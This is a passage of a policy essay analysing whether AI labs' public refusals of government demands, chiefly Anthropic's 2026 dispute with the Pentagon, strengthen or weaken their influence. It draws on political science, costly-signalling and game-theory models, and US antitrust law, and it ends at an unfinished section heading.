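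Senators have also tried to make it easier for AI companies to work together on safety, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Schiff and Republican Jim Banks proposed an amendment, recorded in the Congressional Record, on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks", but the Senate has not voted on it. Even if it passed, companies could not safely assume that it let them agree on which Pentagon terms to reject, because competitors run a much greater antitrust risk when they jointly refuse a customer's terms than when they share information about security threats.

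## Whether refusal strengthens or weakens later influence

Within months of Anthropic's refusal, senators took up the issues covered by its red lines, while Trump and Hegseth made the government's rules harder on suppliers like it. The events of 2026 can therefore be used to argue either that refusal strengthens a lab's later influence or that it weakens it.

People who think that refusing strengthens a company's later influence reason roughly as follows:

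1. A public refusal draws attention to an issue that officials were settling quietly.
2. Attention moves legislators and judges towards the company's position.
3. Bearing a cost makes the company's word credible.
4. The company can later use that credibility to change policy.

This describes two routes, publicity and credibility, and a company could gain from either without the other. People who think that refusing weakens influence reason differently:

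1. Companies influence policy through access, and by supplying something officials rely on.
2. A refusal forfeits both.
3. A competitor accepts the terms, so officials get what they wanted anyway.
4. The quarrel turns partisan, and the company loses one party's legislators.

Losing access would do damage by itself. The competitor and the partisanship would make it worse.

### Bringing a quiet issue into the open

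The argument from publicity owes most to the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, so managers can shape them through expert committees and private talks, which he calls *quiet politics*. His main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

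A company that refuses in public gives up the advantage business normally has when few people are paying attention. But competitors who would have quietly accepted the demand lose that advantage too, and so, arguably, do the officials. Hegseth needed only a memorandum to require "any lawful use" clauses, and few people outside the industry would normally read one. Culpepper was not writing about disputes between a company and a defence ministry, but his reasoning suggests that attention helps whichever side the public prefers.

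The US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, also tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. American Affairs reports that Mark Smith found this after examining more than 2,000 issues on which the Chamber had taken a position. A company with a popular cause therefore has less to fear from publicity than most businesses do.

Refusing does not always attract attention, though. Apple's dispute with the FBI was famous within days, but Yahoo could not legally mention its own, Microsoft's was too technical for most people, and Google left the drone-swarm competition without public comment. Reporters had already revealed Project Maven when Google refused to continue it. The day before Amodei refused, most Americans had heard little or nothing about Anthropic's dispute.

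Officials often create much of the publicity around a refusal. If Hegseth had simply stopped buying from Anthropic, the story would probably have faded quickly, but Trump's order and the designation kept it in the news for months. A company that hopes to change policy by refusing is partly relying on the government to overreact, and a shrewd official would quietly buy elsewhere. Refusing brings publicity when the company is free to speak, the issue is easy to understand and officials respond in public.

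### How attention reaches legislators

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, give an example of public attention changing a law. In early 2013, companies were lobbying over the GDPR, the European Union's draft privacy law, and the public took little notice. Then Snowden's leaks showed that American technology companies had been a channel for government surveillance, and the outrage helped make the GDPR considerably stronger.

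People were angry with the companies as well as the spies, so the companies had a reason to show they were not collaborators. This may help explain why Microsoft and Apple resisted so openly in the following years.

Culpepper and Thelen focus mainly on what they call *platform power*. When millions of people rely on a company every day, politicians hesitate to regulate it for fear of annoying its users. Uber exploited this in the United States by adding a button to its app that let riders object to proposed rules. It did much worse in Denmark, where unions got people to think like taxpayers instead of riders. One union's comic videos about Uber and the welfare state drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

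Users can help a company that refuses a demand only if they depend on the product, share the company's interest in the dispute, and vote where the decision is made. All three conditions held when WhatsApp threatened to leave Britain, but not when Apple withdrew an optional iCloud setting. Google's users in China had no vote that could change the censorship rules.

Anthropic's case fits the theory badly. Claude would not have become worse for any of its users if the Pentagon had won the argument. The people who boycotted ChatGPT were customers, but they were acting as citizens, and they pressured OpenAI rather than Congress.

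Appeals to the public can also irritate the officials making the decision. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million in India promoting a free but limited internet service. The telecoms regulator accused the company of turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against it. Emil Michael made a similar complaint about Anthropic's use of the press in the memorandum justifying the company's designation.

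*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) adds a condition to his earlier study, arguing that attention gives the public an equal chance against business only when people get the same news. If each party's voters hear a different story, attention gives some legislators a reason to act and others a reason to resist. Republicans and Democrats had nearly identical views of Apple's dispute in Pew's poll, but they disagreed sharply about Anthropic's.

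The best evidence for the premise is the text on autonomous weapons that a Republican-led Senate committee accepted in June 2026. But senators had other reasons to write it, and it is not yet law.

### What refusals do to judges

Culpepper and Thelen expect courts to be fairly insulated from public pressure, and Anthropic's cases support this. The D.C. Circuit accepted briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and several trade associations, then ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic based on what she found in the government's own records.

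A refusal affects judges mainly by giving them something to decide. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook "surveillance intermediaries", because the government depends on their cooperation to watch people who use their services. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* he describes three ways in which they resist. They insist on formal procedure and go to court, they redesign products to make surveillance harder, and they rally legislators and the public. By doing so, he argues, they make the police and intelligence agencies answer more to Congress and the courts. Yahoo and Microsoft litigated, and Apple has done all three. (Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

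*Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey, found that companies produced data for about 80 percent of requests, so it is easy to exaggerate how much they resist. A refusal can also lead a court or legislature to settle the dispute in the government's favour. Judges upheld the surveillance that Yahoo had fought, and Congress gave prosecutors the authority that Microsoft had said they lacked.

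### What a costly refusal proves

Any company can say it cares about safety, so officials and the public have good reason to discount the claim. Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem in governments, which may bluff about their willingness to fight. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a resolved person can stand out by sending a *costly signal*, an action with drawbacks that an unresolved person would not accept.

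There are two standard kinds of costly signal. Someone *sinks costs* by giving up something they cannot get back. They *tie their hands* by making a commitment that does them no harm now but would hurt them if they broke it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has applied the idea to AI policy, counts political and reputational damage as well as lost money. Anthropic did both in February 2026. It gave up a contract, and Amodei said publicly that the company could not accept the terms "in good conscience", so it would have been embarrassing to accept them later. Signal and WhatsApp only tied their hands, because Britain never made them carry out their threats.

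A refusal proves something only if a less principled company would not have made it. Suppose that Halden, the invented satellite-software firm, could be either sincere or insincere about its safeguard. A sincere Halden would give up $12 million a year to keep the safeguard, and an insincere one would give up nothing. Either would win some new business if people thought it principled. It refuses when:

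value it places on the safeguard + business gained > cost of refusing

| Cost of refusing | Business gained | Sincere Halden | Insincere Halden |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $5 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| $10 million | $5 million | Refuses | Gives in |
| $20 million | $5 million | Gives in | Gives in |
| $10 million | $15 million | Refuses | Refuses |

Outsiders can tell a sincere company from an insincere one only in the second row. In general, if *c* is the cost of refusing, *b* the business gained and *v* the value a sincere company places on its safeguard, a refusal reveals sincerity when *b* < *c* < *v* + *b*. If *b* is greater than *c*, even a sincere company's refusal is not evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would also profit from refusing.

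In 2016, prosecutors in effect placed Apple in the bottom row by arguing that privacy helped it sell phones. Google's Maven contract was worth only $9 million, too little for giving it up to reveal much about the company's managers. Google's pledge not to build weapons was only weakly binding, since the company dropped it in 2025 with little visible penalty. Yahoo's refusal was the clearest signal because it was secret and so could not win the company any business, but the secrecy also meant that hardly anyone knew about it.

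Giving up the Pentagon contract was by itself a weak signal that Anthropic's objections were sincere, because the company could easily replace the money. But Amodei refused after Hegseth had threatened a designation that Anthropic's finance chief later said could cost billions, and that risk was large enough to deter most companies that were bluffing. Anthropic's later growth does not weaken the signal, because the signal's strength depends on the cost the company expected when it refused.

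Even a perfect signal shows only that the company believes what it says, because an executive can give up a fortune over a mistaken view of what AI can safely do.

### Whether a company can use its credibility

A senator who believes Anthropic means what it says might take its warnings about a new model more seriously, or trust it when it says a proposed law is workable. This is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of it since February 2026. The nearest example, Anthropic's support for California's safety law, came before the refusal.

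Officials also learn from the signal that the company will probably refuse again. A legislator may admire this as integrity, while a procurement officer sees a supplier that could refuse during a war. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated the refusal as a reason for the Pentagon to fear what Anthropic might do. Commerce Secretary Lutnick later praised the company for obeying.

A lab also loses credibility when it breaks other promises. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on when a model is too dangerous to deploy. The company had recently stripped the policy down, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's leaders, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. An official could reasonably ask why the red lines would last longer. Anthropic's best answer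 is that it kept them in February, when the government was threatening its business.

A company that loses something by refusing can become more believable, but mostly to people who already share its concern or don't need to buy from it.

### Influence through access

The opposing argument starts from lobbying, in which companies change policy by meeting officials. Many studies have examined who gets those meetings. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group said the attendees were donors.

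Access also lets a company make itself useful. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing legislators' minds. They provide research, drafting and political advice that these legislators lack the staff to produce themselves. An AI company has plenty of such help to offer, because few officials understand its models.

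*How Quiet Political Connections Drive Corporate Influence* (Acevedo, 2025) describes research by T. L. He suggesting that low-profile political connections are especially useful to companies because they attract little scrutiny. The research concerned how officials allocate resources, and Acevedo suggests that scholars study regulation and enforcement next. Still, the finding gives companies a reason to object in private instead of refusing in public.

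In October 2018, the month Google left the JEDI competition, Microsoft defended staying in the military market despite objections from some of its own employees. Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) argued that a company that withdraws has less opportunity to take part in the debate about using new technology responsibly. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would be "more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw", according to Cheddar's *Microsoft President We Will Contract With Military Despite Employee Backlash* (2018).

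OpenAI gave a similar reason for signing with the Pentagon in February 2026, saying it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the labs. It also told officials they should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked them to try to settle with the company. In return for staying, OpenAI expected a place in a working group that would include the leading labs, cloud companies and Pentagon officials.

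This access has produced little that outsiders can see. The Pentagon designated Anthropic anyway, Google later signed weaker terms than OpenAI's, and the working group does not appear to have announced any change in policy. OpenAI could reply that quiet influence leaves no public record, but for the same reason outsiders cannot check a company's claim to have it.

OpenAI's clause on bought data is the best visible result of continuing to negotiate, but OpenAI owed some of its bargaining power to Anthropic's refusal. Hirschman's point about exit and voice also applies, since a supplier that promises never to leave has less bargaining power.

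A company that sells to a government can still oppose it, and can sometimes refuse one demand while keeping most of its access, particularly if the demand comes from a different part of the government than the company's contracts do. Smith noted in 2018 that Microsoft had sued the government several times over surveillance and immigration, and in 2026 Microsoft supported Anthropic's legal challenge, according to Wiblin (2026).

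### What a refusal forfeits

A company that refuses a government demand usually loses access to the office that made it, but not to the whole government. Anthropic lost access to the Pentagon but was soon negotiating with the White House and the Commerce Department. Microsoft publicly supported the CLOUD Act while still fighting prosecutors over emails it stored. Google won a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract four years after leaving Project Maven, although some officials still distrusted it in 2026. Apple had little special access to the FBI to lose, and Google had little influence to lose in Beijing.

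How much officials need a company seems to matter more than how annoyed they are with it, as the White House's interest in Mythos showed. A refusal is therefore most damaging to a company with one product that only one agency wants.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Anthropic "fundamentally misaligned with reality". As Wiblin summarises him, Thompson reasoned that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will tolerate a company that sets conditions on its use, so Anthropic had to accept a subordinate role or expect the government to try to destroy it.

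Wiblin replied that an abuse of power can be predictable and still be wrong. He added that a government frightened of private AI power would regulate the whole industry rather than single out one lab over a contract. He also thought Anthropic had a good chance of winning an injunction, and Judge Lin granted one the day after Wiblin recorded his remarks. Thompson was right that the government would react harshly, but the government did not destroy Anthropic.

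### When a competitor says yes

The premise that a competitor will step in fits procurement demands well. Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, and OpenAI and Google replaced Anthropic. It also fits Google's departure from China, where Baidu already complied with censorship. Demands backed by legal compulsion are different, because only Microsoft could hand over its customers' emails and only Yahoo could give access to its accounts. Apple seemed just as hard to replace until a vendor broke into the phone.

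Publicity can make it easier for officials to set companies against each other. Culpepper (2021) cites a study of British banking after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose tough reforms, the large banks stopped defending their shared interests and each fought over how the rules would affect its own business. Similarly, each of the AI labs negotiated its own protections in 2026.

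This may not support the usual lesson, because a company that officials can replace within months would probably have had little influence even if it had agreed to their terms. They could still have threatened to replace it whenever it objected in a meeting.

Defenders of staying can answer that most policy decisions don't depend on who has more leverage. Officials have to decide how to test a model, who may use it and what records to keep, and they may welcome advice on these decisions even from a supplier they could easily drop. This seems right, but such advice influences how the government uses a model, not whether it uses the model for a particular purpose. A company that objects only to unsafe methods therefore has a better reason to stay than one that objects to the use itself.

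Nor does losing the contract end the argument over the law, because a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it.

### When the quarrel turns partisan

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) saw the episode as a sign of how far his administration would go to make large technology companies obey. After Trump's attack, a Republican legislator who defended the company risked angering the president and a majority of Republican voters.

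The White House had been quarrelling with Anthropic over state AI laws since 2025, so the refusal was not the only cause of this hostility. Refusal seems to lead to partisanship mainly when a sitting president takes a side and the company already has political enemies. Apple's 2016 dispute divided the parties much less, even though Trump, then a candidate, called for a boycott. Microsoft's case ended with a law that had sponsors in both parties.

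Partisanship has so far hurt Anthropic more than it has hurt the company's ideas. Republican senators accepted standards for human judgment over weapons, but neither chamber's defence bill protects a supplier from punishment for setting limits. A company that cares mostly about the policy might accept that result, but it is a considerable loss for one that hoped to remain an adviser to the Pentagon.

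### Whether suppliers should set the limits

A refusal might change policy and still be wrong if the company had no legitimate authority to decide the matter.

An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), published three days before the deadline, made the basic objection that elected leaders and their appointees, unlike contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. The military adopted radar, jet engines and GPS without a corporate veto. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that even a rule like "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the rule is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions. Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, accepts that this could be a reasonable ground for the government to buy elsewhere.

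Gantt makes the most careful version of the argument. He agrees with both red lines and calls the designation an abuse of power, but he describes such contract terms as "reverse regulation", in which companies regulate the government. He objects that nobody elected Anthropic's leaders and that their successors could quietly drop the terms. He also argues that a private limit can take the place of a public one. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he says, no legislator would have held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about how the administration wanted to use AI. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress passed a surveillance law in response.

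One reply is that a supplier may decline to sell. Gantt concedes that Anthropic had the legal right to set terms, and Thayer, who supports the Pentagon's position, agrees that a company may refuse government business. Unlike a veto, declining to sell doesn't stop the military from doing something, only from using one company's product to do it.

"Veto" was also a strong word for what Anthropic had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that its limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" at their February meeting. (Luckey's point about ambiguous terms survives this, because someone still has to interpret a contract that nobody can enforce by machine.)

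A refusal is harder to defend when the government has no alternative supplier. In February 2026 no other frontier model was in use for the military's most sensitive work, so limits on Claude temporarily limited what the military could do with such models. This is a problem for people who want companies to use refusals to change policy, because a company has the most leverage when the government cannot replace it, which is also when its refusal is closest to a veto. Amodei partly avoided the problem by offering to keep Claude available until the Pentagon had switched, which made the refusal easier to defend but gave up much of the company's leverage.

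Another reply is that Congress can decide. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* asked whether the executive branch, private companies or Congress should set the limits on military AI. A defense secretary is appointed, though people who say elected officials should set the limits often seem to mean the Pentagon. Congress had not yet voted on either of Anthropic's red lines. After a company refuses, Congress can still pass a law forbidding or approving the uses the company objects to.

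This also answers much of Gantt's argument. He worries about private limits replacing public ones, but that concern applies to terms the government *accepts*. He acknowledges that the standoff produced "a spectacle", and senators were drafting bills within weeks. His argument counts more against the contract Anthropic wanted than against its refusal to sign the one it was offered. It also applies fully to any protections in Google's classified contract, and less strongly to those in OpenAI's, because OpenAI published some of them.

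Leaving the matter to the law works only if people can tell what the law allows. Voters can hardly hold officials to a rule that specialists describe in opposite ways. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that American officials have for decades stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programs. The judges in Yahoo's case approved one in secret. Even the labs disagreed about the rules in 2026, when Amodei said that the government could legally buy detailed records of Americans' lives, while OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse such data in bulk.

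Some of Anthropic's defenders claim more than the evidence supports. Wiblin cites a YouGov poll in which Americans favoured letting AI companies restrict military use, and asks whether it is democratic to deny people what they want. But a poll doesn't have the authority of a vote, and answers to polls on this question depended heavily on the wording. Wiblin responds more convincingly to the charge of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answered that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object if the chief starts demanding bribes to let people through.

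Rozenshtein argues that companies help the public govern surveillance when they rally opinion or bring in Congress and the courts, and undermine that control when they redesign products so that the government cannot use its lawful powers. Microsoft's lawsuit and Anthropic's refusal fit the first description better. Apple's encryption is more open to his objection, because a warrant cannot make Apple hand over a key it does not have. Apple can answer that Congress has repeatedly had the chance to ban such encryption and has chosen not to.

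Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) takes neither side. It argues that Congress should restrict any military use of AI that the public finds unacceptable, and strengthen the legal protections in procurement if the public dislikes the government forcing companies to give in. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have done either.

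## What is different for frontier AI labs

Congress has set no limits on military AI, so each lab decides for itself which government demands to refuse. Most of the precedents concern phones, email and search engines. Frontier models differ from those products in ways that change what a refusal can achieve.

### Features that change the older lessons

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so as a group they have a lot of bargaining power. Each has much less on its own, because their models are close substitutes and competitors usually catch up within months. The Pentagon depended on Claude in February 2026, but by May it had agreements with eight AI companies. Apple was in a stronger position in 2016, because no competitor could sign software for an iPhone.

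A lab also keeps shaping its product after the sale, since it trains each new version and decides what that version will refuse to do. The D.C. Circuit treated this training as a way to manipulate the product. The Pentagon can keep a fixed copy of a model on its own network, where the lab cannot alter it, but the copy soon becomes outdated. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their release, so the Pentagon has to trust the lab again with every version. Officials can reasonably see this as lasting control, even if the lab never changes a model it has delivered.

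Models also change faster than courts rule. Microsoft's dispute over the emails in Ireland lasted more than four years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a similar length of time, AI progressed from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. A ruling can still protect later models, but the version that started the dispute will probably be obsolete by then. The delay favours officials, whose orders usually take effect at once.

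The government making the demand is also the lab's customer, export licensor and regulator. In 2016 the FBI had no way to stop Apple from releasing its next phone, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models with a letter. On September 29, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The next day, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun earlier in the year and also covers METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation is not good evidence of retaliation, because it includes OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But a lab that refuses one agency has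 to consider what the others might do.

Finally, officials cannot easily check a lab's safety claims. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets depends on test results, most of which the lab holds, and on battlefield conditions, which the military knows better. Officials also suspect that safety arguments serve the labs' interests. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect themselves from competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. This suspicion makes more sense when a lab calls for a slowdown than when it refuses a contract, because refusing hands business to competitors.

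### Disputes outside the United States

In other countries, the best-known disputes have mostly run in the opposite direction, with officials demanding more safeguards and labs objecting.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer privacy notices. In January 2025 the authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. DeepSeek refused on grounds of jurisdiction rather than safety or rights, replying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered a block on DeepSeek.

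In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had privately lobbied for lighter rules and that some of the changes it wanted had made it into the draft. Other companies wanted similar changes, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for them, but its lobbying seems to have achieved more than Altman's threat.

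In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Elon Musk accused the British government, which was also threatening action, of wanting censorship. Within days his company restricted the image feature. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about a month.

No government in these cases asked a lab to weaken a safeguard. As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have publicly refused such a demand from a government outside the United States. Other governments buy less from the labs, so they have had fewer occasions to make such demands. Chinese officials have much more power over Chinese labs, but a lab there that objected publicly could not count on an independent court, and any refusal would probably stay private. The foreign cases mainly show that a regulator can get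 changes within weeks by blocking a popular product.

### A two-lab example

Suppose a ministry offers a contract worth $10 million in profit if the supplier removes a safeguard. Two invented labs, Arden and Brook, have equally good models, and each must answer without knowing what the other will do.

If both labs accept the ministry's demand, they split the work. If only one accepts, it gets the whole contract, and the ministry punishes the other, costing that lab $3 million. If both refuse, the ministry drops its demand because it needs the software, and the labs split the work with the safeguard in place. Each lab values keeping the safeguard at $4 million, but only if the ministry cannot get around it by using the other lab.

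The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with Arden's first:

| | Brook accepts | Brook refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Arden accepts | 5, 5 | 10, −3 |
| Arden refuses | −3, 10 | 9, 9 |

If Brook accepts, Arden loses $3 million by refusing and makes $5 million by accepting. If Brook refuses, Arden still does better by accepting, making $10 million instead of $9 million. Brook faces the same choice, so both accept and make $5 million each, although they would have made $9 million each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

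In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement describing a similar problem, the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Two labs can keep refusing together if they care enough about the safeguard. If each values it at $6 million, refusing together is worth $11 million to each, more than either could get by accepting while the other refuses. But each lab still has to trust the other to refuse, because refusing alone leaves it $8 million worse off than if both accept.

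More competitors make joint refusal harder to sustain, because a lab that breaks ranks takes a larger share of the work from the others. With *n* equal labs, a total profit of *P* and a safeguard worth *v* to each lab, refusing together pays each lab *P*/*n* + *v*, and breaking ranks pays *P*. Joint refusal therefore holds when:

*v* > *P* × (1 − 1/*n*)

For a $10 million contract, each lab has to value the safeguard at more than $5 million if there are two labs, $8 million if there are five, and $8.75 million if there are eight.

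Labs can more easily refuse together when they expect to negotiate with the government again. In the example of the safeguard worth $4 million, suppose that a lab that gives in can never again count on the other to refuse with it. It gains $1 million now but loses $4 million in each later negotiation. Even a 30 percent chance of one more negotiation is then enough reason to refuse, because the expected loss is $1.2 million. This works only if each lab can see whether the other gave in, which is difficult when contracts are classified, as Google's is.

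Now suppose Arden has a better model, and the ministry loses $2 million for every month it uses Brook's instead. The ministry values removing the safeguard at $12 million. If Brook needs three months to catch up, switching costs the ministry $6 million, so it buys from Brook. If Brook needs nine months, switching costs $18 million, and the ministry does better by accepting Arden's terms. Arden can therefore win alone if its lead is longer than six months.

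The Pentagon did not give in, even though it took about seven months to replace Claude. It lost little each month, partly because Anthropic had promised "an orderly transition to another AI provider", according to the lawsuit quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. The example also leaves out the possibility that the government forces a lab to comply, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. The longer a lab's lead, the more reason officials have to compel it instead of waiting for a competitor to catch up.

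In the example so far, each lab cares only about whether the ministry gets what it wants. But some labs may object to taking part themselves, whatever their competitors do. Arden would refuse alone if it valued staying out at more than $8 million. Amodei's appeal to conscience suggests that Anthropic refused partly for this reason.

### Why labs cannot simply agree to refuse

Arden and Brook could solve their problem by agreeing beforehand to refuse. In the United States this would be legally risky, because section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal regardless of the reasons for them.

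The Supreme Court has rejected defences that the labs might want to use. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. The lawyers argued that they were petitioning the government and that better pay would help poor defendants, but the Court found their boycott illegal. They had received their raise long before the ruling.

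Labs that jointly refused Pentagon terms could reply that they want a safeguard, not more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because the boycotters were seeking equal rights. But the labs compete to sell the product they would be withholding, and a reputation for safety is worth money to them, so a court might not treat them as disinterested citizens. The government would also have an unusual advantage, because the Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act and the United States can sue for triple damages as an injured buyer.

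Such a case can start with little evidence. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, in a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026. (SpaceXAI is Musk's company, which now makes Grok.) The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and uses no internal documents, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

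On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that government mediation would help and that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's later statement as proof that they went ahead anyway.

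This may not be enough for the plaintiffs to win. Executives can endorse the same general idea without agreeing on any specific action, and competitors can work together on safety without slowing down. The case also concerns the pace of development rather than a refusal of a government's terms. But the plaintiffs' theory would fit a joint refusal at least as well, because the labs would have to agree on a specific action.

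The administration has shown little interest in a waiver and called the labs' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Even a friendlier administration would be unlikely to let labs unite against its own contract terms.

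The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' answers on whether competing labs should get special protection if they coordinate on slowing down for safety. The most common answer, published in November, was that the labs need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several experts suggested that the Justice Department issue letters saying whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all. Another thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

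Existing guidance on collaboration between competitors is thin. Regulators withdrew their guidelines from 2000 at the end of the Biden administration and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The old guidelines had a safe harbour for collaborations with up to 20 percent of a market. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants to restore it, but the leading labs together would almost certainly exceed that share.

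Labs still have some lawful options. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Competitors may generally lobby together. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in June 2026 when they called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do not object to labs asking for regulation or to a lab slowing down on its own.

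Each lab may also set its own red lines and publish them, which lets competitors see its position without any agreement. It should announce only what it has already decided, because saying that it will refuse if its competitors do could look like an offer to coordinate.

### A contract term that rivals will accept

Suppose a defence ministry wants a lab to accept an "any lawful use" clause, and two competitors are ready to sign. If the lab refuses, it will probably lose the contract without preventing the use it objects to.

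A lab should usually bargain first, while officials still need its model. OpenAI got a clause on purchased data in March 2026, when the Pentagon was looking to replace Claude. The lab should ask for limits that refer to existing law, since officials find these easier to accept than a supplier's own judgment. It should also ask the ministry to give every supplier the same limits, so officials cannot avoid them by switching models.

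Signing under protest makes little sense here, because the lab is free to decline and a protest would not limit what the ministry could do.

If bargaining fails, refusal makes sense when the lab objects to taking part at all, or when it has an issue that the public can easily understand and legislators might take up. The lab must also be able to survive both retaliation and the loss of the contract. The ministry can fairly say that it needs software it can rely on in a war, so a lab that refuses should offer to help with the handover, although this will weaken its bargaining position.

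### A court order for user data

Suppose a judge orders a lab to hand over a user's conversations. The government cannot get that data from a competitor, but the judge's approval makes it harder for the lab to justify refusing.

A lab should normally comply with a warrant for one named suspect's chatbot conversations. Investigators have long been able to use warrants to get letters and emails, which can be just as private as what people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes. The lab has more reason to resist an order that covers thousands of people, requires it to weaken security for everyone, or indefinitely bars it from telling users.

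A lab should resist by going to court. Microsoft's approach is the best model because the company could appeal without paying daily fines. If a court will not suspend the order, the lab can comply under protest and continue its appeal, as Yahoo did. It can also negotiate the details, such as by providing fewer records or removing names.

OpenAI's experience in a private lawsuit suggests that labs should not expect to win easily. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI publicly objected on privacy grounds but lost, and had to keep preserving them until that September. A lab can reduce this problem by keeping less data before any order arrives, but investigators could then lose evidence of serious crimes.

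### An order to deploy a model before testing is finished

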